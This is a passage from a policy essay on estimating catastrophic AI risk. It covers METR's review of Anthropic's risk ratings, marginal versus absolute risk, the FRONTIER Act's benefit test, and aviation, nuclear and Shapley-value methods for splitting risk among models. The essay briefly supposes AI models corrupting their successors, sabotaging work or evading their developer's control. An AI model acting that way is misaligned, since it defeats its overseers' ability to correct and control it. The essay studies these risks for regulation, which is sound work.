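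METR also made the broader objection that Anthropic's argument didn't rule out an enormous speed-up in AI progress without full automation. This could happen if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research.

METR agreed with the rating because of evidence from outside the report. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research, and METR had its own test results. METR's agreement therefore supports the rating but not how Anthropic arrived at it. METR also agreed that the absolute risk was very low. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, an arrangement METR hopes to change, but the review appeared without redactions.

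In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR expected two corrections to the report: a clearer account of that person's response, and the word "modest" in the description of the software improvements. Neither correction addresses the 50% option or progress that speeds up before full automation.

The August report goes further on both. Anthropic now also measures how many past technical problems from its own work a model can trace to their root cause. Model 2 traced 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks 85% would indicate a full substitute for its research staff. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster but has not yet doubled the normal rate of progress, which is one of the thresholds in its policy.

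### Where Anthropic gives numbers

METR recommended adding a survey option for chances below 1%, or letting staff answer with any percentage. Anthropic has been reluctant to put percentages on catastrophe. In February it wrote that the probabilities for automated R&D were difficult to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. OpenAI's reasoning about its Astra model in August was about capability rather than probability. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. A model could have those capabilities whether the resulting chance of catastrophe was 0.01% or 1%.

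In August, Anthropic published probabilities for one scenario, an attack with a novel biological weapon much worse than COVID-19. As thezvi relays them, a given threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to develop one, an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, mostly on purpose, is 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 for each threat actor, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. The overall estimates that Anthropic cites run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both are ten times the products, which would fit ten such actors, though thezvi had to ask how many there were supposed to be. thezvi also thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental release.

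These numerical probabilities of catastrophe come from a developer's own risk report, but they don't measure the risk added by a single model. They describe how likely the scenario is, without separating what Claude adds from what a well-funded team could do with a rival's model or with none. To estimate Claude's marginal risk, Anthropic would have to estimate the same three steps twice, once with Claude available and once without it.

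A panel couldn't do much to check these figures anyway. If the rate stayed constant until 2100, a risk of 1 in 20,000 per decade would add up to about 0.04%, and 1 in 50 per decade to about 14%. Every median for 2100 in the earlier table of forecasts, from 2% to 12.3%, falls inside that range. Those forecasts are also for a larger disaster, caused by any kind of AI. Anthropic quotes an estimate that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, so a pandemic ten times as deadly would still kill far fewer than the 800 million people that LEAP's question requires.

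### The case for marginal risk, and the case against

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, argues for separating marginal from absolute risk. Before version 3, the company committed to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. It now regards this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build better safeguards and the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore lists separately what it will do regardless of other companies and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

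The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, and Williams and Freund largely accept it. But it encourages the creep described earlier, in which each release's risk looks small beside its rivals' while the total rises. Williams and Freund saw a similar danger in Anthropic's old policy. Its first edition allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used that exception, they write, it would have had an incentive to "argue that the marginal increase in risk was small, even when it wasn't". More bluntly, thezvi uses "You should see the other guy" to sum up the August report's case that Anthropic's good example and safety work make up for pushing the technology forward.

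Anthropic's account of the industry strengthens the objection. In August it acknowledged that rivals train on its models' output without permission and use Claude to build their own AI, that its research spreads, and that its success attracts investment to the field. So a release also makes other developers' systems more dangerous. Suppose a new Claude model adds 0.1 percentage points of risk directly and another 0.3 by helping rivals catch up. MR(m) is then 0.4 points, since removing the model from the world would lower the risk by that much. But the risk "over and above the risks posed by other AI developers' systems" would seem to be only 0.1 points, because the other 0.3 comes from rivals' systems.

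Anthropic partly addresses this problem by publishing the absolute rating alongside the marginal one, since careless rivals can't make the absolute rating look better. In February, both ratings used the same words, so neither depended on the comparison with rivals. Some of the policy's thresholds also use fixed baselines, which don't rise when a competitor releases something. The threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can stand in for scarce experts, compared with, for example, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for automated R&D compares the pace of progress with the pace before AI contributed much.

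Anthropic can still change the thresholds. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but it now requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for the experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may already significantly increase relevant attackers' chance of success but do not meet the new threshold.

### Which figure a panel's total resembles

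A panel's forecast of total AI risk is more comparable to Anthropic's absolute figure than to its marginal one, because the forecast and the absolute figure both cover the whole industry, including risk that would exist without a particular company. The panel's total is only a loose upper bound on the marginal figure.

The absolute figure, however, describes a hypothetical industry in which every developer has Anthropic's models and practices. Suppose there are five developers, and each one like Anthropic adds an independent 0.02% a year. If all five were like Anthropic, the absolute risk would be about 0.1% a year. If four are like Anthropic and the fifth is careless enough to add 0.5%, the real total is about 0.58%. A panel that forecast 0.58% would be right, and so would Anthropic if it reported 0.1%. The panel's number would be higher because of the careless developer, so it would give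 Anthropic no reason to revise its rating.

The two figures cover different periods, though Anthropic's August rating for misalignment includes the chance that existing models corrupt their successors. They also cover different dangers. Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models, which thezvi finds odd, while LEAP's panelists ranked cyberattacks among the most likely causes of a smaller AI disaster.

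Some of these gaps would close if a panel forecast the absolute risk directly. Its members would have to assume that every developer had Anthropic's current models and safeguards, and estimate the probability of a specified catastrophe over the next six months. Their estimate could contradict a rating of "low" if Anthropic first said what range of probabilities the word covers.

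## What a regulator would ask for: the FRONTIER Act

A law could require a developer to define "low". The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the main US bill on advanced AI, would not, but it contains a test that is often impossible to apply without a number.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with two more members of each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since the House sent it to two committees that day. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

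OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less enthusiastic, titling its piece *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Anthropic has been circulating its own draft, which Hashim (2026) calls much weaker in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. But CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives the same casualty and damage thresholds for Anthropic's draft as the FRONTIER Act has, so those thresholds may outlast this bill.

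### The benefit test

The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards are good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. The natural way to do this is to multiply each benefit and each harm by its probability and compare the totals, but the bill doesn't require this calculation or any numerical probability. An assessor who wrote "very low" would arguably have taken probability into consideration.

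A verbal description of the risk is sometimes enough to decide whether a model should pass. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion, and the only catastrophe it could cause would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm equals the benefits if the catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening. An assessor who is confident that the real chance is well below 2% can pass the model without deciding whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%.

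But suppose the same model could kill 800 million people, and the assessor values each life at $10 million. The harm would then be $8 quadrillion, and the expected harm would equal the benefits at a probability of 1 in 400,000. "Very low" might mean 1 in 10,000, which would make the expected harm 40 times the benefits, or it might mean 1 in a million, in which case the model would pass.

The test barely constrains harms close to the bill's severity threshold. Fifty-one deaths at $10 million each come to $510 million, so this model would pass even if it were certain to cause them. The standard also doesn't require cheap precautions once the benefits exceed the expected harm. A model with $20 billion in benefits and $15 billion in expected harm is acceptable even if a $1 million filter would halve the harm.

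The bill also limits "catastrophic risk" to risks that are "foreseeable and material", but doesn't set a probability at which a risk becomes material. A one-in-a-million chance of 800 million deaths is 800 expected deaths, but an assessor who looked only at the probability might call it immaterial and leave it out of the weighing.

The bill provides for an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for assessments through regulation and could later require numerical estimates.

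Existing rules elsewhere don't require numbers either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no benefit test. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but they can describe both in words. The FRONTIER Act would restrict state laws on the same subjects, so it might override some or all of SB 53.

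The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more demanding. Companies that sign it commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples include a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, and a one-word score such as "moderate". Anthropic's ratings would already fit that format.

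### What counts as a catastrophe

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk differs from LEAP's question about the death of a tenth of humanity in almost every respect.

| | FRONTIER Act | LEAP's 10% question |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | More than 10% of humanity killed |
| Role of AI | Materially contributes to the harm | Directly causes the catastrophe |
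| Which AI | One developer's frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Any AI |
| Kind of event | A single incident of one of three listed kinds | Any kind |
| Period | None given | Deaths within five years, with forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 |

LEAP's death threshold is about 16 million times the bill's, so a forecast for the larger event sets no upper limit on the risk that the bill covers. For example, a single model could add one percentage point to the chance of an attack that kills 60 people by 2030. That estimate is more than three times the LEAP experts' 0.3% for the larger event, but both could be right.

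The bill's definition includes smaller disasters than LEAP's list does, but it doesn't cover everything on that list. It covers only incidents in which a model does one of three things. The model might help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

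Many disasters don't fit the bill's definition. If an AI system made an honest mistake in running a hospital's oxygen supply and 60 patients died, that would not clearly be any of the three. Yet errors in critical infrastructure were high on the LEAP panel's list of likely AI disasters. The bill also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so even some of the worst disasters might fall outside it. If the US military lawfully used an AI model to detect incoming missiles and a false alarm started a nuclear war, LEAP's panelists could count the deaths, but the bill's definition might not cover them.

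The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across separate incidents. If a model helped 30 unconnected poisoners kill 40 people each, 1,200 people would die, but no incident would pass the threshold. If a model stole $20,000 from each of 100,000 small firms, an assessor would have to decide whether to count the $2 billion total as one incident or 100,000. Under the bill, a fall in the value of a company's shares is not a loss of property.

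The missing time period matters less if benefits and danger both build up steadily, because a longer period then increases both by about the same proportion. It is a real problem if somebody steals a model, or if the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, because copies may stay dangerous long after most users have moved on to something better. An assessment covering only the next six months could then include most of the benefits but only a small part of the risk.

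### A baseline without rival models

The bill contains part of a baseline, though it never uses the word. It excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if the public can get substantially similar information "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is, roughly, any general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. A developer can therefore exclude the risk from information that is also in a textbook, but not from information that is otherwise available only from a competitor's chatbot. SB 53 has the same exclusion. Anthropic's marginal rating, by contrast, uses a baseline that includes rivals' systems.

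A model's marginal risk can depend entirely on the choice of baseline. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of building a weapon with textbooks and a search engine, and a 5% chance with information from any one of three equally capable models, one of which is new. If the new model disappeared, the attacker would use one of the others, so its marginal risk is zero when the baseline includes rival models. Its marginal risk is four percentage points when the baseline excludes all foundation models.

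On that second baseline, each of the other two models also adds four points. The three figures sum to 12 points, but removing all three models would lower the attacker's chance by only four, so a regulator couldn't add up every developer's figures to get a field-wide total. The figures also wouldn't predict the effect of an order against one company, since suspending the new model alone would leave the attacker's chance at 5%.

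It is less clear that the bill keeps rivals' models out of the baseline everywhere. The exclusion applies to information, but the weapons part of the definition covers "assistance that is not publicly available" and doesn't mention foundation models. "Publicly available" can't include assistance that is public only because the developer released the model in question, or a developer could escape the definition by releasing its model to everyone. The clause presumably covers assistance that people can't get elsewhere. A developer could argue that "elsewhere" includes a rival's model, and nothing in the clause rules that out. SB 53 avoids this problem because its weapons clause covers "expert-level assistance" whether or not the public can get it from another source.

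For models that attack computer systems by themselves or evade control, the bill has no exclusion based on what rivals offer. A developer would have to argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to the harm. That would be difficult if the model had carried out the attack, even if another model would otherwise have done the same. The owners of the five asbestos mines were in a similar position.

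Benefits also have to be measured against a baseline, and the bill doesn't supply one. If three models are equally good at designing drugs, the newest adds nothing to a world that already has the other two, but a lot to a world with no foundation models. A developer would prefer to count all of its model's benefits but only the risk beyond that of its rivals' models. The exclusion for information prevents part of this on the risk side. A consistent assessor would use the same baseline for benefits and risks, but the bill doesn't require it.

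### Where a forecasting panel could fit

The bill would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the company's safeguards and governance were adequate to meet the benefit test, including for models the company uses only internally. If the IVO found that a model failed the test in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

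An IVO could run a forecasting panel. Applicants for a licence propose their own metrics and methods, and an IVO may subcontract part of an assessment to an organisation with specialised expertise, so it could hire a body like the Forecasting Research Institute. The IVO would also have access to the developer's staff and unredacted records. Without such access, panelists would have little evidence on which to base a forecast about one unreleased model.

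Conflict-of-interest rules might shrink the panel, because they would also apply to subcontractors, and some of LEAP's experts work in industry. Regulations not yet written would determine whether someone who spends an hour on a survey counts as a subcontractor's personnel. But the developer chooses its IVO, and an IVO that wants clients may prefer not to hire forecasters known for high risk estimates.

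The bill's expert panels are a less natural place for this forecasting. Each would deal with one or more specific catastrophic risks, but it would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking IVO licences, not assess models. A panel might still use forecasts when advising on revocation. One ground for revoking a licence is that models the IVO verified did not meet the benefit test, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The panel could not settle whether a model had met the test just from whether a catastrophe had occurred, since an event with a 0.5% chance still happens one time in 200, and a dangerous model could go a year without causing one. It would need its own estimate of how dangerous the model had been, and it could seek forecasts to get one.

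The Secretary could also use forecasts when exercising emergency powers. If the Secretary had published a method for judging imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary would have to apply it before issuing a final order against a model, but not before issuing a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The method could include a forecasting panel if the panel could answer within those 45 days.

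The Under Secretary could order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier one. Two panels could then see the same records and separately answer the same question about the same model, a check that LEAP and AIRO don't provide for any single model. A large gap between the panels' answers would be a reason not to rely on either.

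## Dividing a total among models: the aviation method tried on AI

An assessor under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge one model at a time, but most existing forecasts are totals for the whole field. The obvious shortcut is to divide a panel's total by the number of models and compare each developer's figure with its model's share. British aviation regulators once divided a total in a similar way among the things that can go wrong on an aircraft, and engineers still use the resulting number.

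### One in a billion

US and European rules require any "catastrophic failure condition" on a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", meaning that its probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. Such a condition is usually a combination of faults that would kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the number comes from British work on Concorde that began in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that about 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the aircraft's systems, and reasoned that Concorde's systems should do no worse. That gave a limit of one severe accident per ten million flight hours from all system failures combined.

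The trouble was that nobody could easily check a design against that limit. As the European regulator explains in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, it is impossible to know whether an aircraft meets the target until engineers have analysed all its systems together numerically. The British regulators found this somewhat impractical for Concorde. They assumed instead that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and they gave each an equal share:

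(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

EASA describes the figure of 100 as an arbitrary assumption, but an aircraft still meets the target if it has no more than 100 such conditions and each is within its limit. This is because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. If the aircraft has 300 such conditions, the total could be three times the target.

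The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, and a calculation below one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The agency also warns that these probability values are not its goals or expectations for accident rates. It considers it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by crews or maintenance workers, and EASA excludes sabotage from its definition of the outside events that engineers consider. Much of the danger from AI comes from people misusing models or from models acting against their developers' wishes. These dangers are more like the human mistakes and sabotage that aviation leaves out of the calculation than the failures it includes.

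The British regulators also divided a target. One in a billion is the highest probability that a designer may allow for each of the 100 conditions, and nobody claimed that each condition really had that probability. A panel's total is a forecast, so dividing it produces a limit only if a regulator first decides that the total is the most risk it will accept.

Some proposals for AI do start from a limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to be divided among capabilities with advice from experts. A developer that wanted to concentrate on coding might allot more of it to the risk of cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) adds up separate maximum risks for datasets, hardware and models to get the budget for an AI system. Both divide the risk within one organisation, which can decide how to allocate it. Only a regulator with authority over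 all rival developers could divide a total among them.

### How US nuclear regulators judge a change

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a plant's total risk without dividing it. When an owner wants to change a nuclear plant's approved design or operation, the NRC looks at how much the change would add to the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core. The method is in Regulatory Guide 1.174, whose latest version dates from January 2018, according to the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

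If the change adds less than one in a million per reactor-year, the NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total, unless something suggests that the total is well above one in 10,000. For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner has to show that the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider larger increases. It describes these boundaries as approximate and reviews a request more closely as the numbers approach them.

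The total therefore helps decide how large an increase is acceptable, but the owner has to calculate the increase separately. The NRC also asks for the cumulative effect of earlier changes when a request comes close to the limits. Twenty changes that each added 0.9 in a million would each count as very small, but together they would add 18 in a million. AI developers who compare every release with the latest rival have no equivalent of that running total.

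A regulator could copy this structure for AI by having a panel forecast the total risk and being stricter about new AI models when that forecast was high. But a nuclear plant's owner can calculate both the total and the increase from one detailed model of the plant. For AI, the panel would estimate the total and a developer would estimate the increase, and they might disagree on nearly every important question.

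According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, European transport regulators require that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Applying this rule doesn't require a figure for total risk. It works well when a new train replaces an older one. But a new AI model is often added to the models already in use, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is no more dangerous than any of them.

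### Spreading a forecast over years

To try the aviation method on AI, one first needs a rate for a short period, to take the place of the accident rate per flight hour. AIRO's forecasts, which come from four AI models, are the most convenient because they cover several horizons and all date from September 10, 2026. The forecast for the end of 2030 was 0.47%, and that is 4.3 years away from the forecast date. With a constant hazard rate,

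h = 1 − (1 − 0.0047)^(1/4.3) = 0.11% a year

AIRO also forecast the next 12 months directly, at 0.01%. The constant rate is 11 times as high. The forecast of 12.3% by 2100 covers 74.3 years and gives 0.18% a year, 18 times the 12-month forecast. The forecast of 6% by 2050 gives the largest gap, at 0.25% a year, or 25 times the 12-month forecast.

These multiples are rough because the published figures are rounded. A figure of 0.01% could have been anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the multiple of 11 could be as low as 7 or as high as 22. Even at 7, the constant rate is a poor guide to the coming year.

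If we treat the four medians as one forecaster's opinion, we can work out the rate for each period in turn. For example, to survive until 2050, the world has to survive until the end of 2030 and then for another 20 years. The chance of surviving those 20 years is 0.94 ÷ 0.9953, or 94.4%, which implies a hazard rate of 0.29% a year.

| Period | Implied hazard rate per year | Multiple of the first year |
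|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% | 1 |
| September 2027 to end of 2030 | 0.14% | 14 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 29 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 14 |

The annual risk rises steeply after the first year, peaks somewhere between 2031 and 2050, and then falls by about half. Spreading a long-horizon total evenly over the years it covers would therefore overstate the risk of a release this year by a factor of ten or more.

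LEAP's figures are more likely to mislead on this point because they look so regular. Averaged from the start of June 2026 to the end of each target year, the experts' medians of 0.3%, 2% and 5% imply rates of 0.07%, 0.08% and 0.07% a year. Because the earliest target year is 2030, the medians don't show how the experts would spread the danger over the years before then. Almost no danger in the first year and more in the next three would fit the medians just as well as the steady 0.07% a year that a reader might reasonably infer. Finding out which pattern the experts expect would require asking them for a 12-month forecast.

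Aviation regulators had an easier task because they counted flight hours. If airlines fly twice as much, the expected number of accidents doubles but the rate per hour stays the same. A yearly rate for AI doesn't adjust for this kind of growth, and 2035 may have far more models than 2026, with abilities that nobody has yet tested.

### Dividing a year's risk among models

The next steps use the 12-month forecast because it avoids the problem with time. AIRO's counterpart to the British estimate that a tenth of severe accidents came from aircraft systems is AI's share of the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AIRO put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause within 12 months at 0.04%, and AI accounts for about a quarter of that. AI's share also depends on the horizon. By 2050 the forecasts are 6% for AI and 8.5% for any cause, so AI's share is about 70%.

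Next comes the number of models. Assume, for the sake of the arithmetic, that developers release 25 significant models during the year and that each carries an equal part of the risk:

0.01% ÷ 25 = 0.0004%, or four in a million

Starting from the constant rate of 0.11% would have given 44 in a million.

The figure of 25 is as arbitrary as the 100 conditions on an aircraft. With 10 releases, each release's share would be 10 in a million, and with 100 it would be one in a million. A developer that releases a large model and two cheaper versions of it could count them as one release or three.

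The year's new models also account for only part of the year's risk. If models already in use account for 60 of the 100 in a million, the 25 new ones share the remaining 40, or 1.6 in a million each. Release dates also affect each model's share, because a model released in the eleventh month has only a few weeks to cause a catastrophe that the forecast would count.

Equal division is also least accurate for the model that a regulator most needs to know about. If one unusually capable model accounts for half of the year's risk, its share is 50 in a million and the other 24 have about two each. An equal share of four would be about double the correct figure for each of the 24, but less than a twelfth of the correct figure for the most dangerous model.

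Aviation regulators can accept crude shares because engineers then analyse each failure condition and add a backup or change the design if it is too likely. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why this is hard to do for AI. An engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network can't be divided into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

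They still think the risk is worth estimating, but in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A band wouldn't distinguish 1.6 in a million from four in a million, though it might distinguish the model at 50 in a million from the others. The assessor would have to choose the band from evidence about the model, so dividing the total by 25 would contribute nothing.

### Why marginal risks need not add up

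Even with perfect information about every model, a regulator could not divide the total into marginal risks. Suppose three developers have interchangeable models, like those in the earlier weapons example. Older systems alone create a 0.2% chance of an AI catastrophe over some period. With one, two or all three of the developers' models, the chance is 1%.

Each model again has a marginal risk of zero, given the other two, so the marginal risks add up to zero even though the models together raise the risk by 0.8 percentage points.

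Developers are aware of this problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's position that its safety framework will reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. In the example, safeguards on one model would achieve nothing until the other two models had them too.

Marginal risks can also add up to more than the total increase in risk. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, perhaps because one is good at designing a weapon and the other at planning the laboratory work. If the risk is 0.2% with neither or only one of them, and 1% with both, then removing either model would lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points. Each model therefore has a marginal risk of 0.8 points, and the sum is 1.6 points, twice the actual increase.

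Both patterns can occur within a single cyberattack. In the model that Anterola and colleagues use, an attacker can break into a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If each method has an independent 60% chance of working, the attacker gets in 84% of the time. Removing one method lowers that by 24 points, so the two marginal effects add up to 48 points, far less than the total of 84. After breaking in, the attacker has to complete every remaining phase. If there are two phases and each succeeds half the time, the chance of completing both is 25%. Making either phase impossible would remove all 25 points, so the two marginal effects add up to 50 points, more than the total of 25.

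Anterola and colleagues sum expected harm across kinds of attack and compare a world with AI to one without it. Expected losses from different kinds of attack can be summed even if the attacks are related, just as an insurer can add the expected costs of fire and flood. But the result measures the expected harm that AI as a whole adds, which still has to be divided among models.

### Shares that do add up

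An attributed share is the part of the total that a rule assigns to one source, with all the parts adding up to the total. One such rule is to divide the total equally. Lloyd Shapley proposed a more careful rule in game theory in 1953, for dividing the gains from cooperation.

A model's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the risk when the models are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the example with three interchangeable models, the first one added raises the risk by 0.8 points and the other two add nothing. Each model comes first in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is (0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 6, or about 0.27 points. The three values add up to 0.8 points, and older systems account for the other 0.2 points of the 1% total.

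If two models are dangerous only together, the second to arrive always adds the whole 0.8 points. Each model arrives second in half of the possible orders, so each gets 0.4 points. For comparison, the table also includes a simpler case in which two models each contribute 0.4 points regardless of the other.

| Models | Marginal risk of each | Sum of marginal risks | Shapley value of each | Sum of Shapley values |
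|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, any one is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| Two, both needed | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Two, separate effects | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

All figures are in percentage points. The last row is the only one in which the marginal risks add up to the increase that the models cause together.

The same rule would give each of the five asbestos mines a fifth of the blame for the worker's cancer, though closing any one of them would have changed nothing. That seems fair, and Shapley values may well suit a regulator who wants to divide liability or set a budget for each developer. But they don't measure how much blocking a release would reduce the risk. If three models are interchangeable, blocking one of them leaves the risk at 1%.

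The shares are also easy to manipulate if regulators apply them model by model. When a fourth interchangeable model appears, each model's share falls from 0.27 to 0.2 points and the total doesn't change, so a developer could lower its model's figure by releasing a near-copy. Adding up the shares of each developer's models would help somewhat, since the developer with two of the four would have 0.4 points and its rivals 0.2 each.

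The bigger obstacle is the number of estimates, because Shapley values require the risk for every possible combination of models, including combinations that will never exist. An expert could estimate the eight combinations of three models in an afternoon, but twenty-five models have more than 33 million. In practice, someone would have to group similar models and guess the risks.

### A ceiling on one model's marginal risk

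A total does put a limit on a model's marginal risk, even if it can't be divided into marginal risks. If the release is certain, the limit is T itself. If it isn't, the panel has to say how likely the release is. Call that probability q, write R for the chance of catastrophe if the developer releases the model, and write B for the chance if it doesn't. The panel's total is the weighted average of the two:

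T = q × R + (1 − q) × B

Neither part can be negative, so q × R cannot be more than T, and R cannot be more than T/q. The marginal risk is R − B, which cannot be more than R. It follows that

MR(m) ≤ T/q

As before, T and the marginal risk have to cover the same event and horizon, and R and B have to reflect what the release causes.

AIRO's total of 0.47% by the end of 2030 limits a model with a 90% chance of release to a marginal risk of at most 0.52 percentage points by that date. If the chance of release is 10%, the ceiling is 4.7 points. An unlikely release could be very dangerous without affecting the total much, because forecasters give its risk little weight. If the chance of release is below 0.47%, the ceiling is above 100% and rules out nothing.

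Rearranging the same equation gives the marginal risk exactly:

MR(m) = (T − B)/q

Suppose the total is 0.47% and the release is 50% likely. If B is 0.4%, the marginal risk is 0.14 percentage points. If B is 0.47%, the marginal risk is zero, and if B is 0.5%, the model makes the world slightly safer. The ceiling applies when B is unknown and could be zero, which would mean that all the danger from AI depended on this one model.

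The ceiling can expose an overstated risk but not an understated one, which is presumably what regulators worry about more. If a developer was certain to release a model and reported that it added 0.1 percentage points of risk over the next 12 months, that figure would exceed AIRO's total of 0.01%, so at least one of the two would have to be wrong. But if the true marginal risk were 0.009 percentage points and the developer reported one in a billion, the ceiling would not reveal the error.

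A forecast total can cap a model's risk only if the forecast event includes everything the model's risk figure covers. If the event is broader than that, the cap still holds but is looser. AIRO's and LEAP's forecasts are for events too narrow to include the smaller disasters that the FRONTIER Act covers, so they can't cap the risk of those disasters.

### Adding up what developers report

The sum of developers' figures is a better test for understatement, if the figures are attributed shares. Suppose the developers of all 25 models calculate their shares by the same rule, for the same catastrophe and the same 12 months, and the shares add up to 30 in a million. AIRO's total is 100 in a million. The other 70 in a million might belong to older models or to unreported systems, such as those that companies use only internally. If a large gap remains after a fair allowance for these, either the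 developers' figures are too low or the panel's is too high.

This check can show that the industry as a whole is too optimistic, which the ceiling cannot do, but it can't show which developers are responsible. It also misses errors that cancel out. If one developer reports a risk of two in a million when the true figure is 20, and another reports 20 when the true figure is two, the sum is correct but the more dangerous model looks safer.

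A regulator who added up marginal risks instead would learn very little from a mismatch between the sum and the total. If three models were interchangeable, their developers could each truthfully report zero when the total was 1%. Older systems would account for only 0.2 points of that gap, and the other 0.8 would be missing even though no developer had misreported. If two models were dangerous only together, their developers could each report 0.8 points, and the sum of 1.6 points would exceed a total of 1%.

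One version of the check needs no rule for dividing the blame. Each developer would report the probability that its model materially contributes to a catastrophe, which is close to the FRONTIER Act's wording. If every AI catastrophe involves at least one model, these probabilities must add up to at least T, for the same reason that the combined risk from an aircraft's 100 conditions can't exceed the sum of their limits. The sum may well be higher than T, because a disaster with two contributing models counts twice. If the sum is lower than T and every model is included, at least one estimate is wrong.

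In either version, only a large gap between the sum and the total would be informative. AIRO's 12-month total could be anywhere from 50 to 150 in a million because of rounding alone, and the forecasts for 2050 from the four AI models behind it differ by a factor of five. A sum of 30 in a million might be slightly too low or far too low, but a sum of one in a million would be hard to reconcile with AIRO's total. Developers would also have to report numbers, because a rating like Anthropic's "low" can't be added to anything. The FAA attaches a range to each of its terms. "Remote", for instance, covers probabilities from about one in 100,000 down to one in ten million per flight hour.

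### Using the total as a factor

A total can also be one of the inputs to a per-model figure. This suits sabotage, where Anthropic's own example is a model that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half. If the chance of such sabotage is 0.1% and the total without it is 5%, the model adds

0.1% × 50% × 5% = 0.0025 percentage points

or one in 40,000. The answer depends directly on which total goes in. LEAP's median of 2% by 2100 for slow progress would make it 0.001 points. AIRO's forecast of 19% by 2100 for a catastrophe from any cause, which may be closer to what Anthropic means by a global catastrophe, would make it 0.0095.

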